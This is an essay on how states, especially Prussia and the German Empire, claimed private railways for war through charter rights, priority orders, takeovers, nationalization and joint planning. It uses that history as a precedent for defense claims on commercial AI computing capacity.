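# Military Control of Railways as a Precedent for Defense Claims on AI Computing

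## Why armies claimed railways, and the kinds of claim a state can make

Military control of railways is the body of legal rights, planning arrangements and emergency powers through which states obtained rail transport for war. It developed between the 1830s, when the first main lines opened, and 1920, when the United States government handed back the network it had run during the First World War. Most of these railways were civilian businesses that carried coal, grain, mail and passengers, and armies needed the same track, engines and wagons, often for only a few weeks. Dual-use infrastructure means facilities like these, which mainly serve civilians but which armed forces also need. A military claim is any right of the armed forces or the state to use, direct or own this civilian capacity for defense.

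Officials and analysts, chiefly in the United States, now make or propose defense claims on the commercial computing capacity used for artificial intelligence. They base some of these claims on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense contracts ahead of civilian ones. Railways are an earlier case of a largely commercial network that armies came to depend on.

### What a railway could carry, and what limited it

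In 1830, the year the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, a British regiment travelled 34 miles on it in two hours. The march would have taken two days, according to Pratt (1915) in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest*, an early English history of the subject. In 1851, Austria moved a division of 14,500 men, with 48 guns and 464 vehicles, 187 miles from Cracow to Hradish in two days, and the men arrived fresh. Pratt estimates that marching would have taken fifteen days, though his assumptions (twelve miles a day, one day's rest in seven) give closer to eighteen.

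German writers had seen the military use of railways before anyone had tried it on that scale. Friedrich Harkort, a Westphalian industrialist, argued in 1833 that 150 wagons could take a brigade from Minden to Cologne in a day, and that a line along the right bank of the Rhine would let Prussia meet a French crossing before it developed. Officials called his ideas nonsense. A Berlin pamphlet of 1836 conceded that railways might carry guns and supplies but claimed that troops would arrive sooner on foot. Helmuth von Moltke, later chief of the Prussian general staff, took Harkort's side in the early 1840s. "Every new development of railways is a military advantage," he wrote, in the English version printed by the military-history site Weapons and Warfare. He argued that a few million would do more for national defense if spent on finishing the railways than on new fortresses. Unlike a fortress,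 a railway lets the same troops defend several places. Moltke also had a personal stake in railways, since he was one of the first directors of the Hamburg–Berlin line, according to the biographical article *Count Helmuth von Moltke*.

The doubters had some evidence by 1850. In the early winter of that year, Austria took twenty-six days to move 75,000 men about 150 miles by rail to the Silesian frontier. They could have walked there in the same time. Pratt blames single track, too few staff and wagons, bad weather, poor preparation, and the absence of rules for moving troops. The division moved in 1851 was a much smaller force, so the comparison is imperfect, but the later movement carried about two and a half times as many men per day.

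A railway's military capacity is the amount it can deliver to a given place in a day, which is limited by whatever is scarcest. The first limit is track. On a single-track line, trains running in opposite directions can pass only at sidings, so loaded trains going forward compete for the line with empty ones coming back. *Die Eisenbahnwehrkräfte in den europäischen Großstaaten*, an article from the early 1890s in the German magazine *Die Grenzboten*, gives the French planning figures as 40 to 50 military trains a day on a double-track line and 18 to 20 on a single-track line, with fifty wagons per train and at least ten minutes between trains. If spacing were the only limit, 144 trains could run in a day. The double-track figure is much lower, presumably because it allows for other work, such as loading horses and guns, watering engines, changing crews and clearing the trains at the far end.

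In the war of 1859 between Austria and France, both sides had problems with rail transport. Austrian stations filled with supplies that nobody could forward. Empty wagons came back so late that staff in Vienna had to assemble many troop trains at the last moment, and on the steep Semmering Pass crews had to split each train into three. The French railways performed far better, carrying 604,000 men in 86 days, but food did not keep up with the soldiers. The day after defeating the Austrians in June, the French troops had only mouldy biscuit to eat, and they could not pursue.

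The number of separate lines leading to the front also mattered. In 1866 Prussia had five and Austria only one. Die Grenzboten gives this as the main reason Austria was still assembling its army when the Prussians were ready, even though Austria had started arming earlier. The magazine argues that France, despite its dense network in 1870, lacked a military railway organization and had too few sidings, loading tracks and wagons on its secondary lines.

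The same figures show why troop trains displace civilian trains. In the summer of 1870 the German states carried 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and vehicles to the French frontier in 1,200 trains, about 290 men, 70 horses and seven vehicles to a train. At that rate, a division the size of the Austrian one of 1851 needs about fifty trains. By the French planning figures, fifty trains take up a double-track line for a full day, or a single-track line for nearly three, and any other traffic has to wait. Even one troop train can displace more than one civilian train, because it holds up faster traffic behind it at the 25 to 30 kilometres an hour that the French planned for, and its engine and wagons are taken from the stock that moves ordinary freight.

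A railway with spare capacity can carry an army without displacing other traffic. For ten days in April 1859, the Paris–Lyons company carried an average of 8,421 soldiers a day without interrupting its ordinary traffic. Once a line is full, however, somebody has to decide who waits and who bears the loss, and military claims are largely ways of making those decisions.

### Six ways to get the same train

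Suppose a private company owns a single-track line from a garrison town to a port. It runs eighteen trains a day, which is all the line can take. A coal train for the port's gasworks uses the six o'clock slot each morning. The army wants that slot on Tuesday to move a battalion.

Thirty years earlier, in return for permission to build, the company accepted a charter clause obliging it to carry troops on demand at a fixed fare. When an officer presents a written demand, the company must provide a train. This is a reserved right, a duty to serve the military that the state writes into law or a charter in peacetime for use when needed. It settles that the battalion will travel and at what price, but may leave the departure time open.

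A priority order changes only the sequence in which a company serves its customers. On Monday evening a government office instructs the company to run the troop train at six and hold the coal. The company's staff carry out the instruction, the company collects the fare, and the other seventeen trains run as usual. The equivalent under the Defense Production Act is a rated order, which a supplier must normally accept and fill before unrated orders.

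A government that has to send such instructions every hour may prefer to run the line itself. In a takeover, the state directs the business for a time while the owners keep their title. Its appointee can cancel the coal train for a month or send the company's engines to another railway, which an order about one shipment would not allow. The United States took over railways in this way during the Civil War. An act of January 1862 let the president seize any railroad when he judged that public safety required it, put the employees under military control, and provided for commissioners to assess compensation. The War Department used the power sparingly. Pratt counts 2,105 miles of line taken over, in Virginia, North Carolina and the military division of the Mississippi. The department returned each stretch once it no longer needed it, and an executive order of August 1865 formally restored all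 the lines to their owners.

Under nationalization, unlike takeover, the state gains title to the railway, with or without compensation, and keeps it after the war ends. Prussia bought most of its private lines. On a state-owned railway the army needs no charter clause, because the responsible minister can instruct the railway's managers. State ownership changes whom the army has to persuade, but it adds no capacity to the line. A gasworks still needs its coal delivered, and a civil ministry that depends on freight revenue may guard its freight slots as stubbornly as any company.

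Even when an army has a legal right to a train, somebody has to know beforehand how many horses the battalion has, whether the station has a ramp for them, and where the coal train can wait. Joint planning settles these details in peacetime. Two bodies usually did this work. The railway section was the general staff office that planned military transport by rail, and the line commission was a pair or small group of military and railway officials responsible for military traffic on one set of lines. They produced the military timetable, a prepared schedule of troop trains that replaces the civilian timetable on mobilization. On the imaginary line, that schedule gave the battalion the six o'clock slot two years ago. Joint planning can't compel a railway company to cooperate, so it works only if the company is willing or has a legal duty to do so. Such planning is what Austria most obviously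 lacked in 1850 and again in 1859.

Planning and takeover also differ on who should run the trains. Some years before 1914, a British war secretary asked Sir Charles Owens, then or formerly general manager of the London and South Western Railway, whether the railways could cope with an emergency. Owens staked his reputation that they could, provided railwaymen continued to manage them.

The army can also pay for capacity of its own. It might buy two engines and some wagons, or sign a contract under which the company keeps the six o'clock slot free all year for a fee. The gasworks never had that slot, so it isn't displaced when the army uses it. This differs from a reserved right because the company agreed to sell a definite quantity, whereas the charter clause imposed an open-ended duty on it. The defense budget pays for the capacity, including a slot that stands empty on most mornings. That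 may be cheap for a battalion, but to carry the fifty trains of a division, let alone a whole army on mobilization, a state would have to keep entire railways idle.

### Chips, data centers and the companies that own them

Compute is the processing capacity of accelerators, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Accelerators perform very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training and running a model requires. Nvidia's H100 is a common type, and analysts use it as a unit for adding up the capacity of different makes of chip. A data center is the building that houses the chips and their power supply, cooling and network connections. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) estimates that a site drawing 100 megawatts takes about 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel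 to build.

A cloud provider rents out computing capacity in data centers. An AI developer trains advanced AI models, often in data centers it does not own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing capacity. Google combines all the roles, designing its own accelerators, owning data centers, renting capacity to others and training models in its Google DeepMind division.

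| AI developer | Estimated compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
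| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Largely its own group, SpaceX |

Epoch AI built these estimates from financial filings, analysts' figures and disclosures about electric power, and the ranges are too wide to say with confidence whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. Ownership is easier to describe. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The roles also shift quickly. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors.

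The railway company on the imaginary line owned the track and the engines and employed the people who ran them, so one demand on one company could produce a train. Control of compute is more divided. A claim on Anthropic would cover its models and staff but few of the chips the models run on, while a claim on the cloud provider would cover the chips but not the models. Data centers do fit the definition of dual-use infrastructure. The Pentagon's main cloud program, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, uses the same commercial servers and power supplies as private industry. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute goes too far when it concludes from this that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has "effectively vanished." Sharing a building with civilian customers does not mean that the military is short of room in it, and the soldiers on the Paris–Lyons line in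 April 1859 were not short of room either.

States claimed railways because a few days could decide a campaign, nothing else could move an army nearly as fast, and a line at capacity could not serve everyone. Some claims got them the trains when war came and others did not, and the burden fell in different cases on shareholders, taxpayers or customers whose freight was delayed. These outcomes are documented, but it is much less settled whether the states' reasons for claiming railways also apply to compute.

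## Military rights over private railways in Prussia and the German Empire

Private companies built most of Prussia's first main lines. Until the state owned these lines, it had to rely on reserved rights to run troop trains on them. Those rights were written into Prussian law in 1838 and, after 1871, into the constitution and statutes of the German Empire.

### The Railway Act of 1838

Under the Prussian Railway Act of 3 November 1838, a company received permission to build, the right to expropriate land along its route, and thirty years' protection against a rival line between the same places. In return it had to build the route the ministry approved, maintain the line, carry most mail free and accept limits on its charges. It also gave up any claim on the state for war damage, even if its own government tore up the track to stop an enemy.

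Under Section 42, the state could buy the line with all its equipment once thirty years had passed since the line opened. It could do so only when the track toll, the charge other operators paid to run trains on the line, came up for revision, and it had to give at least a year's notice. The company kept possession until the state had paid the shareholders and taken over the debts. These terms also applied to companies that already existed in 1838.

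The price was twenty-five times the average total dividend of the previous five years, paid to the shareholders. The state also took over the company's debts and received its reserve fund and any money owed to it. The Magdeburg–Leipzig railway, for example, had 2.3 million thalers of share capital. An average dividend of 4 percent, or 92,000 thalers a year, would have made the price 2.3 million thalers, the face value of the shares. A dividend of 10 percent, the most the company could distribute, would have made it 5.75 million. A line that had paid no dividend for five years would cost the state only the company's debts, so a railway with great military value but little traffic would be cheap.

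However, the purchase right was useless in an emergency. The Magdeburg–Leipzig line opened along its full length in August 1840, so Prussia could not have bought it before August 1870, when it had already been at war with France for some weeks. Even if Prussia had given notice a year earlier, the purchase would have added no engines or wagons.

The state could demand more from railways it helped finance. The Lower Silesian–Mark Railway, which was to run from Frankfurt an der Oder to Breslau, obtained a state guarantee of 3½ percent on its shares. Under its statutes of 1843, the finance ministry could take over the management if the state had to top up the shareholders' interest three years running, or if the subsidy in any one year exceeded 1 percent of the share capital. The ministry then had to account for the revenue and pass the profit on to the owners. The company could have its railway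 back after three consecutive years of earnings above 3½ percent. The statutes thus set fixed conditions for starting and ending a peacetime takeover, but it was triggered by the cost to the treasury rather than by a threat of war.

### Where the lines ran

Companies needed approval for their routes, so the war ministry could object before construction began. It had much less power to make investors build a line they did not want. In 1842 Carl Eduard Pönitz, a Saxon writer on military affairs, published a plan for a network of strategic lines covering all of Germany, designed mainly for defense against France and Russia. He appealed to both patriotism and economic advantage, and according to Pratt his book helped persuade the German military authorities to study the question themselves.

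Merchants chose the route of the Rhenish Railway, one of the most important early lines in the Rhineland, to reach the port of Antwerp without depending on the Dutch, who controlled the mouth of the Rhine. The line ran west from Cologne and met the Belgian network in 1843. It could carry Prussian troops towards the frontier, but nobody planning only for defense would have started with it, because it lay entirely on the left bank and an invader from the west could have reached it without crossing the river. Harkort's proposed line on the right bank would have kept the Rhine between the trains and a French army.

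Baden's state railway stopped building the Wutach Valley Railway, close to the Swiss border, at the village of Weizen in 1876 because it expected little traffic from the hills beyond. Construction resumed in 1887 because the army wanted a route to the upper Rhine that avoided Swiss territory. Heavy military trains needed gentle gradients, so the engineers laid the line in loops and took it through a spiral tunnel, using about 25 kilometres of track to cover a straight-line distance of about ten. The Empire bore much of the cost of this route, which a commercial railway would hardly have paid for.

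The state also built railways on a larger scale. In an 1877 dispatch, *Mr. Davis to Mr. Evarts*, the American envoy in Berlin reported that military railways were under construction between Berlin and the French frontier. The route to Metz later became known as the *Kanonenbahn*, or cannon railway. *Eisenbahnwesen*, the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index of railway business in the Reichstag (the elected imperial parliament), lists three laws from 1877 to 1879 for new lines in Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871. One of them extended the network to the fortress town of Thionville and added a second track to a section nearby. The Empire owned the main railways in Alsace-Lorraine, so it did not have to persuade shareholders.

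### The railway articles of the imperial constitution

The Empire had twenty-five member states, and several of them ran railways. Prussian law could not bind these state railways or private railway companies outside Prussia. The constitution of April 1871 therefore gave the Empire its own powers over railways, largely copied from the North German constitution of 1867.

| Article | Main provisions | Applied to Bavaria |
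|---|---|---|
| 41 | The Empire may build lines needed for defense or general commerce, or license private builders, over a member state's objection. Existing railways must accept connections from new ones. | Yes |
| 42 | Member states manage their railways as one network and build new lines to common standards. | No |
| 43 | Railways adopt common operating and police rules. The Empire sees that they keep their lines safe and have the necessary rolling stock. | No |
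| 44 | Railways run enough passenger and freight trains, with through services between lines. | No |
| 45 | The Empire supervises fares and freight rates and works to lower them. | No |
| 46 | The emperor may order cheap rates for food in times of distress. The Empire may set building and equipment standards for Bavarian lines important for defense. | Second provision only |
| 47 | Railways obey imperial requests to use their lines for defense and carry troops and war material at uniform reduced rates. | Yes |

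Article 41 gave the Empire its strongest power over routes. The Empire could build a defense line at its own expense or grant a private builder the right to expropriate land. Either required an ordinary law, passed by majorities in the Reichstag and the Bundesrat, the council of the member states' governments. Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in the Bundesrat, so it needed 13 more. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had only 14 between them, so a state that did not want the line on its territory needed many allies to stop it. The article also abolished existing companies' legal right to block parallel lines, except where they had already acquired it. This weakened one of the main things Prussia had offered investors in 1838.

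Davis translated the duty to accept new connections as falling on "every existing railway company". The German text, *Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs*, uses *Eisenbahnverwaltung* (railway administration), which also covers a line run by a state government, so a member state could not escape the duty by owning the railway. Article 47 applied just as broadly, even to Bavaria, which had negotiated exemptions from most of this section of the constitution.

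Article 47 required the managers of every railway to obey the imperial authorities' defense requests "without hesitation". It sets no limit on the number of trains and does not require a state of war. It has no provision for the freight that a troop train displaces, although Article 44 obliges the same railways to run the freight trains that commerce needs. It does not cover construction either, so on its plain wording it gave the army the use of the railways as they stood.

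### The War Services Act of 1873

The War Services Act of 13 June 1873 made this general duty specific by listing everything the army could demand from civilians in wartime, including horses, ships and services from local communities. A separate part covered railways. The bill took from March to June to pass, and members proposed a dozen sets of amendments, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek.

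The act required every railway administration to stock the fittings its wagons needed for carrying men and horses, to transport the armed forces and their supplies, and to hand over staff and any material useful for building or running railways. The third duty went beyond Article 47, because it let the army remove engines, rails and drivers from the line. The army needed them most in enemy territory, where it had to repair captured railways and run them with its own crews.

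The army's control over a railway depended on how close the line was to the fighting. In or near the theatre of war, the military authorities in effect took over operations. They decided whether service should start, continue, stop or resume, and if a railway did not comply, they could carry out the order themselves and charge the railway for it. Farther from the fighting, railway managers continued to run their own trains, and line commissions passed on the army's requirements.

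The army had to pay railways for military transport under a general tariff set by the Bundesrat, and to compensate them for the operating material they handed over. The tariff prevented companies from holding out for a better price when the army needed them most, and it let the army know in advance what a train would cost. Companies were still better off than under an unpaid levy. The tariff did not compensate merchants whose freight was delayed by troop trains.

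The implementing ordinance followed in April 1876, almost three years after the act. Both were still in use at the outbreak of the First World War, when Baden's interior ministry printed them together in *Reichsgesetz über die Kriegsleistungen* (1914).

### A company that obeys and still cannot deliver

On paper, these laws left a railway company almost no grounds for refusal, but a company that does not want to refuse is a harder test of them.

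A hypothetical railway with a double-track main line receives a lawful order on the first day of mobilization to send off fifty trains of fifty wagons within twenty-four hours, roughly enough to carry a division. The order requires 2,500 wagons. The company owns 1,500, and 500 of those are away on other railways with ordinary freight. Even if its managers cancel every civilian train and work through the night, the remaining 1,000 wagons are enough for only twenty trains.

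The War Services Act was a partial remedy, since the Empire could order other railways to send wagons. But in a general mobilization, those railways would need their wagons for their own troop trains. Article 43 made the Empire responsible for ensuring that railways had enough rolling stock, but in the German text "enough" is defined by the needs of traffic. That wording would be hard to read as a duty to keep a thousand wagons idle for a war.

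Even if the wagons arrive, only twelve trains can leave in a day, because the garrison station has a single ramp long enough for a military train and loading horses and guns takes two hours. The main line could carry forty or fifty. A second ramp would double the number of departures, but building one would take weeks or months, and the order allows one day. The French army had run into the same shortage of ramps in 1870.

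The Empire made progress on incompatible railway rules through legislation. If neighbouring railways use different signals or braking rules, a train may have to change crews at the boundary or wait for a driver who knows the line. The North German Confederation, the Prussian-led union that preceded the Empire, issued common railway police rules on 3 June 1870, about six weeks before the war with France. New rules for Germany as a whole replaced them in January 1875, and Oldenburg published these that March in a state ministry notice (*Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums*) in its law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt für das Herzogthum Oldenburg*. The new rules rested on Articles 42 and 43, which did not bind Bavaria, so they could not by themselves govern a train's whole journey from Saxony to Munich.

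The wider law meant to implement the railway articles progressed much more slowly. The Reichstag's index shows that the North German parliament had asked for action on Articles 41 to 47 in 1869 and for a full railway law in 1870. The Empire set up a railway office in June 1873. In February 1874, and again in November 1875, the deputy Minnigerode asked the government when the law would come. Davis wrote in 1877 that there had been "some legislation" on passenger travel and compensation for injuries, but that the Empire had not used its greater powers over railways.

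Ten years later, it was still unclear whether railways had to undertake new construction for defense. In May 1887 the deputy Friedrich Hammacher proposed an imperial law requiring railways to permit and carry out alterations needed for defense, "in particular" new tracks, which suggests that Article 47 did not clearly cover them. He withdrew the motion after a debate, and a line's owner could still argue that the duty to carry troops did not include a duty to build for them.

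Funding was a problem even where the tracks existed. A siding for troop trains needs maintenance every year but earns almost nothing in peacetime. In March 1893 the deputies Lender and Hug proposed that the Empire contribute to the upkeep of railways built for defense. The Reichstag voted the proposal down, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek. Without that contribution, a private company had good reason to build as few such sidings as the government allowed.

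## Why Prussia bought its private railways

In December 1879 both houses of the Prussian parliament voted to buy several of the kingdom's largest private railways, and by the end of the 1880s the state owned almost all the main lines. Nationalization helped the army by removing an obstacle that imperial law had left in place. The state could now order a siding or a second track for troop trains without first settling whether a company had to build it. But the government had other reasons for the purchase and spent far more effort explaining those to parliament.

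### The mixed system

Until 1850 private companies ran all of Prussia's railways, according to the cabinet that proposed the purchase. After that the state built or bought some lines, often because no investor wanted them, and managed some private lines for their owners. Contemporaries called this the mixed system. The state's part grew in 1866, when Prussia annexed Hanover and other territories along with their railways, and again after 1871, when the government spent some of the French war indemnity on new lines.

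Much of this growth was unplanned. The treasury had guaranteed interest to the shareholders of some railways, and it sometimes lost less by taking over a railway than by continuing to top up the payments. Other companies ran out of money halfway through construction. The state also decided to build a line from Berlin to Wetzlar, a long section of the cannon railway towards Metz, because its use was almost entirely military and no company would have built it. Prussia could therefore build its most military line without owning the other railways. At this stage the lower house opposed buying all the private railways, and the commerce minister, Heinrich Achenbach, was undecided.

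In 1877 fifty separate managements ran 17,948 kilometres of railway in Prussia. Private companies managed 9,648 kilometres, or 54 percent, and the state managed most or all of the rest. In late 1879 the cabinet told parliament that the state ran more than half. The Spectator, a British weekly, reported in October 1879 that Berlin controlled about 11,000 kilometres and had about 5,000 left to acquire. That total of about 16,000 kilometres is almost 2,000 below the cabinet's figure for 1877, so the two must have counted differently.

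Railways were also becoming less profitable. Between 1871 and 1873 the revenue of Germany's railways rose by about a quarter, to 746 million marks, but their operating costs rose by half and their surplus fell from 298 million to 289 million. A depression followed, and shareholders who had bought for the dividends of the boom years had reason to consider an offer for their shares.

### The attempt to put the railways under the Empire

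Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the Empire and head of the Prussian government, first tried to unify the railways at the imperial level. He intended the Imperial Railway Office, founded in 1873, to enforce a railway law for all of Germany. Banzawa (2012), in *What caused the failure of nationalisation of the railway system in Germany?*, describes the 1874 and 1875 bills for such a law, neither of which passed the Bundesrat.

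In 1876 Bismarck proposed that the Empire should own the railways, beginning with Prussia's. The Prussian parliament authorized the transfer of the kingdom's own lines, but the other member states, including Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg, would not accept the plan. Their own railways gave them revenue and a say over freight rates, and an imperial network would have been run from Berlin. In December 1877 Bismarck admitted that nationalization had failed.

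Most historians explain this failure by saying that the member states defended their autonomy. Banzawa adds that the Imperial Railway Office was badly designed for its job. It had about twenty permanent posts in Berlin and no regional branches, so it depended on written reports from the railways it was supposed to supervise. It received orders in September 1873 to compile national railway statistics, but the first volume did not appear until 1882. A commission needed 42 meetings to agree on the forms. The Prussian ministry, which already had a working statistical system, issued 21 regulations on the subject in the 1870s and notified the imperial office of only eight.

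These details explain the office's poor supervision better than they explain why the Empire never got the railways. The first bill failed when the office was less than a year old, and even a better-organized office would have faced governments that did not want to give up their lines.

The office's second president, Albert Maybach, resigned in February 1877. By the spring of 1879 he was Prussian minister of public works and used the post to pursue state ownership. Prussia could buy railways on its own territory with only its own parliament's consent, without asking Bavaria. The elections of autumn 1879 had given Bismarck a lower house that would probably pass whatever he proposed.

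The purchase also gave Prussia a way around the defeat of 1876. The Spectator repeated an estimate from the *Deutsche Rundschau*, a German review, that buying the remaining private lines would bring half of Germany's railways under Prussian control. The other states would keep their railways but have to exchange traffic with a neighbour far larger than any of them.

### How the state paid

The Railway Act of 1838 let the state buy a line after thirty years for twenty-five times its average dividend. The Spectator thought the government could fall back on this right if a company held out. But in the document that accompanied the bill, the cabinet listed the purchase clause among the provisions of the act that had never been of practical use, and proposed to negotiate with each company instead.

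In a slump, the formula could set too high a price. Suppose a hypothetical company has 60 million marks of share capital, and over five years its dividends fall from 9 percent to 8, 6, 4 and finally 3. The average is 6 percent, or 3.6 million marks a year, so the statutory price is 25 times that amount, or 90 million. If the state borrows this sum at 4 percent, it pays 3.6 million a year in interest, but the latest dividend was only 1.8 million, so it starts out losing 1.8 million a year.

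Suppose the government instead offers the shareholders a fixed 5 percent. They receive 3 million marks a year, well above the current dividend but below the five-year average, and they no longer bear the risk of a bad year. Government bonds worth 75 million marks pay that much at 4 percent interest, so the state takes on 15 million less debt than under the formula. It still has to raise the railway's annual profit by 1.2 million to break even. The purchase makes financial sense only if traffic recovers or a single management is cheaper than many.

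To buy a railway, the government negotiated a contract with the directors, and the shareholders voted on it. Parliament had to approve the contract and provide the funds. The state then took over management in return for a fixed annual rent. The company kept its title at first, because under company law winding it up at once would have caused serious loss. Shareholders later exchanged their shares for government bonds, and the railway became state property. Until then the arrangement resembled a takeover, except that both sides expected ownership to transfer.

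The cabinet presented this as a fair bargain. It argued that a railway was worth more to the state than to its shareholders, so the state could pay them their previous income, "or even a little less", and leave both sides better off. In the same document, it warned that the government could not keep sparing private companies the full competition of the state lines for much longer, and that it expected to make greater demands as their supervisor. A company that refused to sell would therefore face more competition and stricter supervision from the state that wanted to buy it.

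Three companies, the Berlin–Stettin, the Magdeburg–Halberstadt and the Cologne–Minden, had accepted terms by October 1879. Shareholders in the Berlin–Potsdam–Magdeburg railway voted three to one against, but it too passed to the state in 1880. The historian Volker Then has called the change to state ownership "the last entrepreneur's decision". This description fits the companies that sold early for a secure income, but it is harder to apply to a company whose shareholders first refused and then found that the government owned the neighbouring railways.

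A further law in February 1880 allowed the state to continue buying. It bought the Berlin–Anhalt railway in 1882 and sped up its purchases from 1884. *Die Gefahren der Eisenbahn-Centralisation und ihre Verhütung*, an article in Die Grenzboten, treated the votes of December 1879 as the decisive step. Although the article was about the dangers of railway centralization, it described state control as a necessary stage for railways throughout continental Europe.

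### The cabinet's case

The cabinet set out its reasons in a document of about sixty printed pages. The Railroad Gazette published it in English in New York in 1880 as *The Argument for State Railroad Ownership*. Most of the document is about the cost of dividing one network among many managements.

| Argument | What the cabinet pointed to |
|---|---|
| Duplicate managements | 8,518 people worked in the central offices of the Prussian railways in 1877 and earned 16.2 million marks. |
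| Complicated tariffs | German railways used 63 local tariffs, 383 tariffs for through traffic and 665 special rates for particular goods. |
| Duplicate lines and stations | Three separate lines joined Berlin to the Rhenish-Westphalian industrial district. At 175 stations passengers and freight changed from one railway to another. |
| Poor use of wagons | Freight wagons ran empty for more than a third of the distance they covered. |
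| Private monopoly | Companies gave large shippers secret rebates, and growing companies absorbed small ones. |
| Customs policy | Cheap through rates for imports weakened protective duties. |
| Finance | The state could borrow on better credit and set losses on one line against profits on another. |
| Defense | The army needed rapid concentration of troops, direct lines and suitable stations. |

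Divided ownership wasted wagon capacity. Each company charged the others rent for using its wagons. When trade was slack, a company that received another's wagon hurried to send it home, loaded or not, to save the rent. Some companies moved the goods into their own wagons at the boundary. When trade was brisk, every company wanted its wagons back at once. The Rhenish Railway had 12,333 freight wagons in 1878, and on an average day 2,798 of them were on other lines. A single owner could have sent each wagon to the next waiting load.

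Competing companies had also tried to share traffic by agreement, often by taking it in alternate months. Each company then had to keep enough engines and men to carry all the traffic in its own month and had little for them to do in the next. Some freight went by routes twice as long as the shortest.

The savings were probably smaller than the cabinet implied. Dismissing everyone in the central offices would have saved about 4 percent of the railways' 373 million marks in freight receipts, and the state could not have dismissed them all. The companies paid each other 15 million marks a year in wagon rent, but unification would have saved only the clerical work of calculating it, since the money just moved from one railway to another. The cabinet conceded that wagons would often have to run empty anyway, because coalfields send out far more than they receive. Its strongest argument for savings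 concerned new construction and rolling stock, but it gave no estimate for either.

The Spectator's writer rejected the economic argument. He claimed that, excluding the very small companies, the existing state lines used twice as many workers as private lines for the same work and charged more to carry goods. He gave no supporting figures, and the comparison is difficult. The state had acquired some of its railways because they could not cover their costs, and a line with little traffic needs more staff per ton carried whoever owns it.

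The document is more persuasive on regulation. The cabinet argued that the government could not protect the public without supervising private railways so strictly that it ruined them. A company ordered to run unprofitable trains or rebuild a station had less money for its other obligations. As evidence, the cabinet cited the recent railway boom, in which no newly chartered independent company had finished its line to the approved plans with the money it had. The government let some of them open unfinished lines because refusing would have bankrupted them and left whole districts without trains.

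Even so, Prussia could have tried to curb monopoly without buying the railways. Under the 1838 act, other operators were eventually to run their own trains on a company's track for a toll. The cabinet dismissed this as unsafe except over short distances. Rival operators might have kept freight charges down, but offices would still have been duplicated, and the army would still have had to negotiate with a private owner over its sidings.

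Uniform technical rules did not require state ownership either. The railways' own association, founded in 1847, included both private and state managements. In *The Association of German Railway Administrations (Verein Deutscher Eisenbahn-Verwaltungen) 1847-1914*, Flood (2020) credits it with creating a standardized network and calls it Germany's railway authority in all but law. Flood did not find the internal records of the companies that ran its secretariat, so his larger claims about its political influence rest partly on inference. But the association's technical work weakens the cabinet's claim that only a single owner could make the railways compatible.

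### One page on defense

The cabinet gave defense about one page and commerce and freight rates about eleven, but the page on defense contains some of the strongest language in the document. The cabinet wrote that, with borders like Germany's, defense was of "preponderating importance" in deciding how the railway system should develop. The state had to provide direct lines able to carry any wartime traffic, connect them with every military district, make sure stations could load troops and guns, and prepare some structures for demolition. It also had to consider where railway employees were stationed, so that a line could switch to military use at once.

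The cabinet also mentioned defense in passing elsewhere. It used defense to explain why Prussia should not imitate Britain and the United States, where geography made it a secondary concern. It raised defense again when discussing the limits of its legal powers. The government claimed the right to order a second track, a rebuilt station or altered wagons for reasons that included national safety, but the companies disputed that right. Even where the right was clear, officials and companies could disagree about whether the army needed the track. When the cabinet listed the advantages of state ownership at the end, it mentioned efficient use of capital, fair administration, simple and cheap rates, and protection against harmful tariffs, but did not mention defense.

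The section may be short because the army already had a legal claim to trains under the imperial constitution, so the cabinet had no need to ask for one. The cabinet may also have preferred not to discuss war plans in a public document. Neither explanation suggests that defense was the main purpose. A government with a friendly majority, eight years after a victorious war, had little reason to play down a popular argument and write much more about commerce and freight rates.

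Some of the proposed savings would also have hurt the army. The cabinet thought three lines between Berlin and the western industrial district were extravagant, since any one of them could have carried the ordinary traffic. But three lines towards the Rhine would have been very useful in a mobilization, as Prussia's five lines had been against Austria in 1866. The cabinet also hoped to manage with fewer engines and wagons, although a wartime timetable required far more of both than daily trade did. A planner thinking mainly of war would have defended this spare capacity, or at least asked who would pay to keep it.

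Moltke, by now chief of the general staff, supported state ownership. A soldier had good reason to, since the army would have fewer managements to deal with and a common pool of wagons, and a minister could order new track from his own officials. The cabinet did not cite Moltke, and his support shows only that the purchase suited the army, not that the army caused it.

Prussia's choice of lines does not show whether it was buying for trade or for war. The Cologne–Minden railway joined the two towns in Harkort's 1833 plan for moving troops by rail, but it was also one of the main coal and iron railways of western Germany, so a government with either aim would have wanted it early.

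### Tariffs, revenue and power

Customs policy fits the timing of the purchase better. In the summer of 1879 Germany adopted protective duties on manufactured goods and grain, but railways could undo part of their effect by charging less to carry foreign goods. For example, if the duty on a ton of imported iron were 10 marks, and railways carried it to a German city for 6 marks less than they charged a German producer, the duty would protect that producer by only 4 marks. Railways offered such rates on long international routes because many lines competed for the traffic. The cabinet wrote about two pages on the problem, twice what it wrote on defense, and argued that the state was obliged to stop private railway rates from defeating its customs laws.

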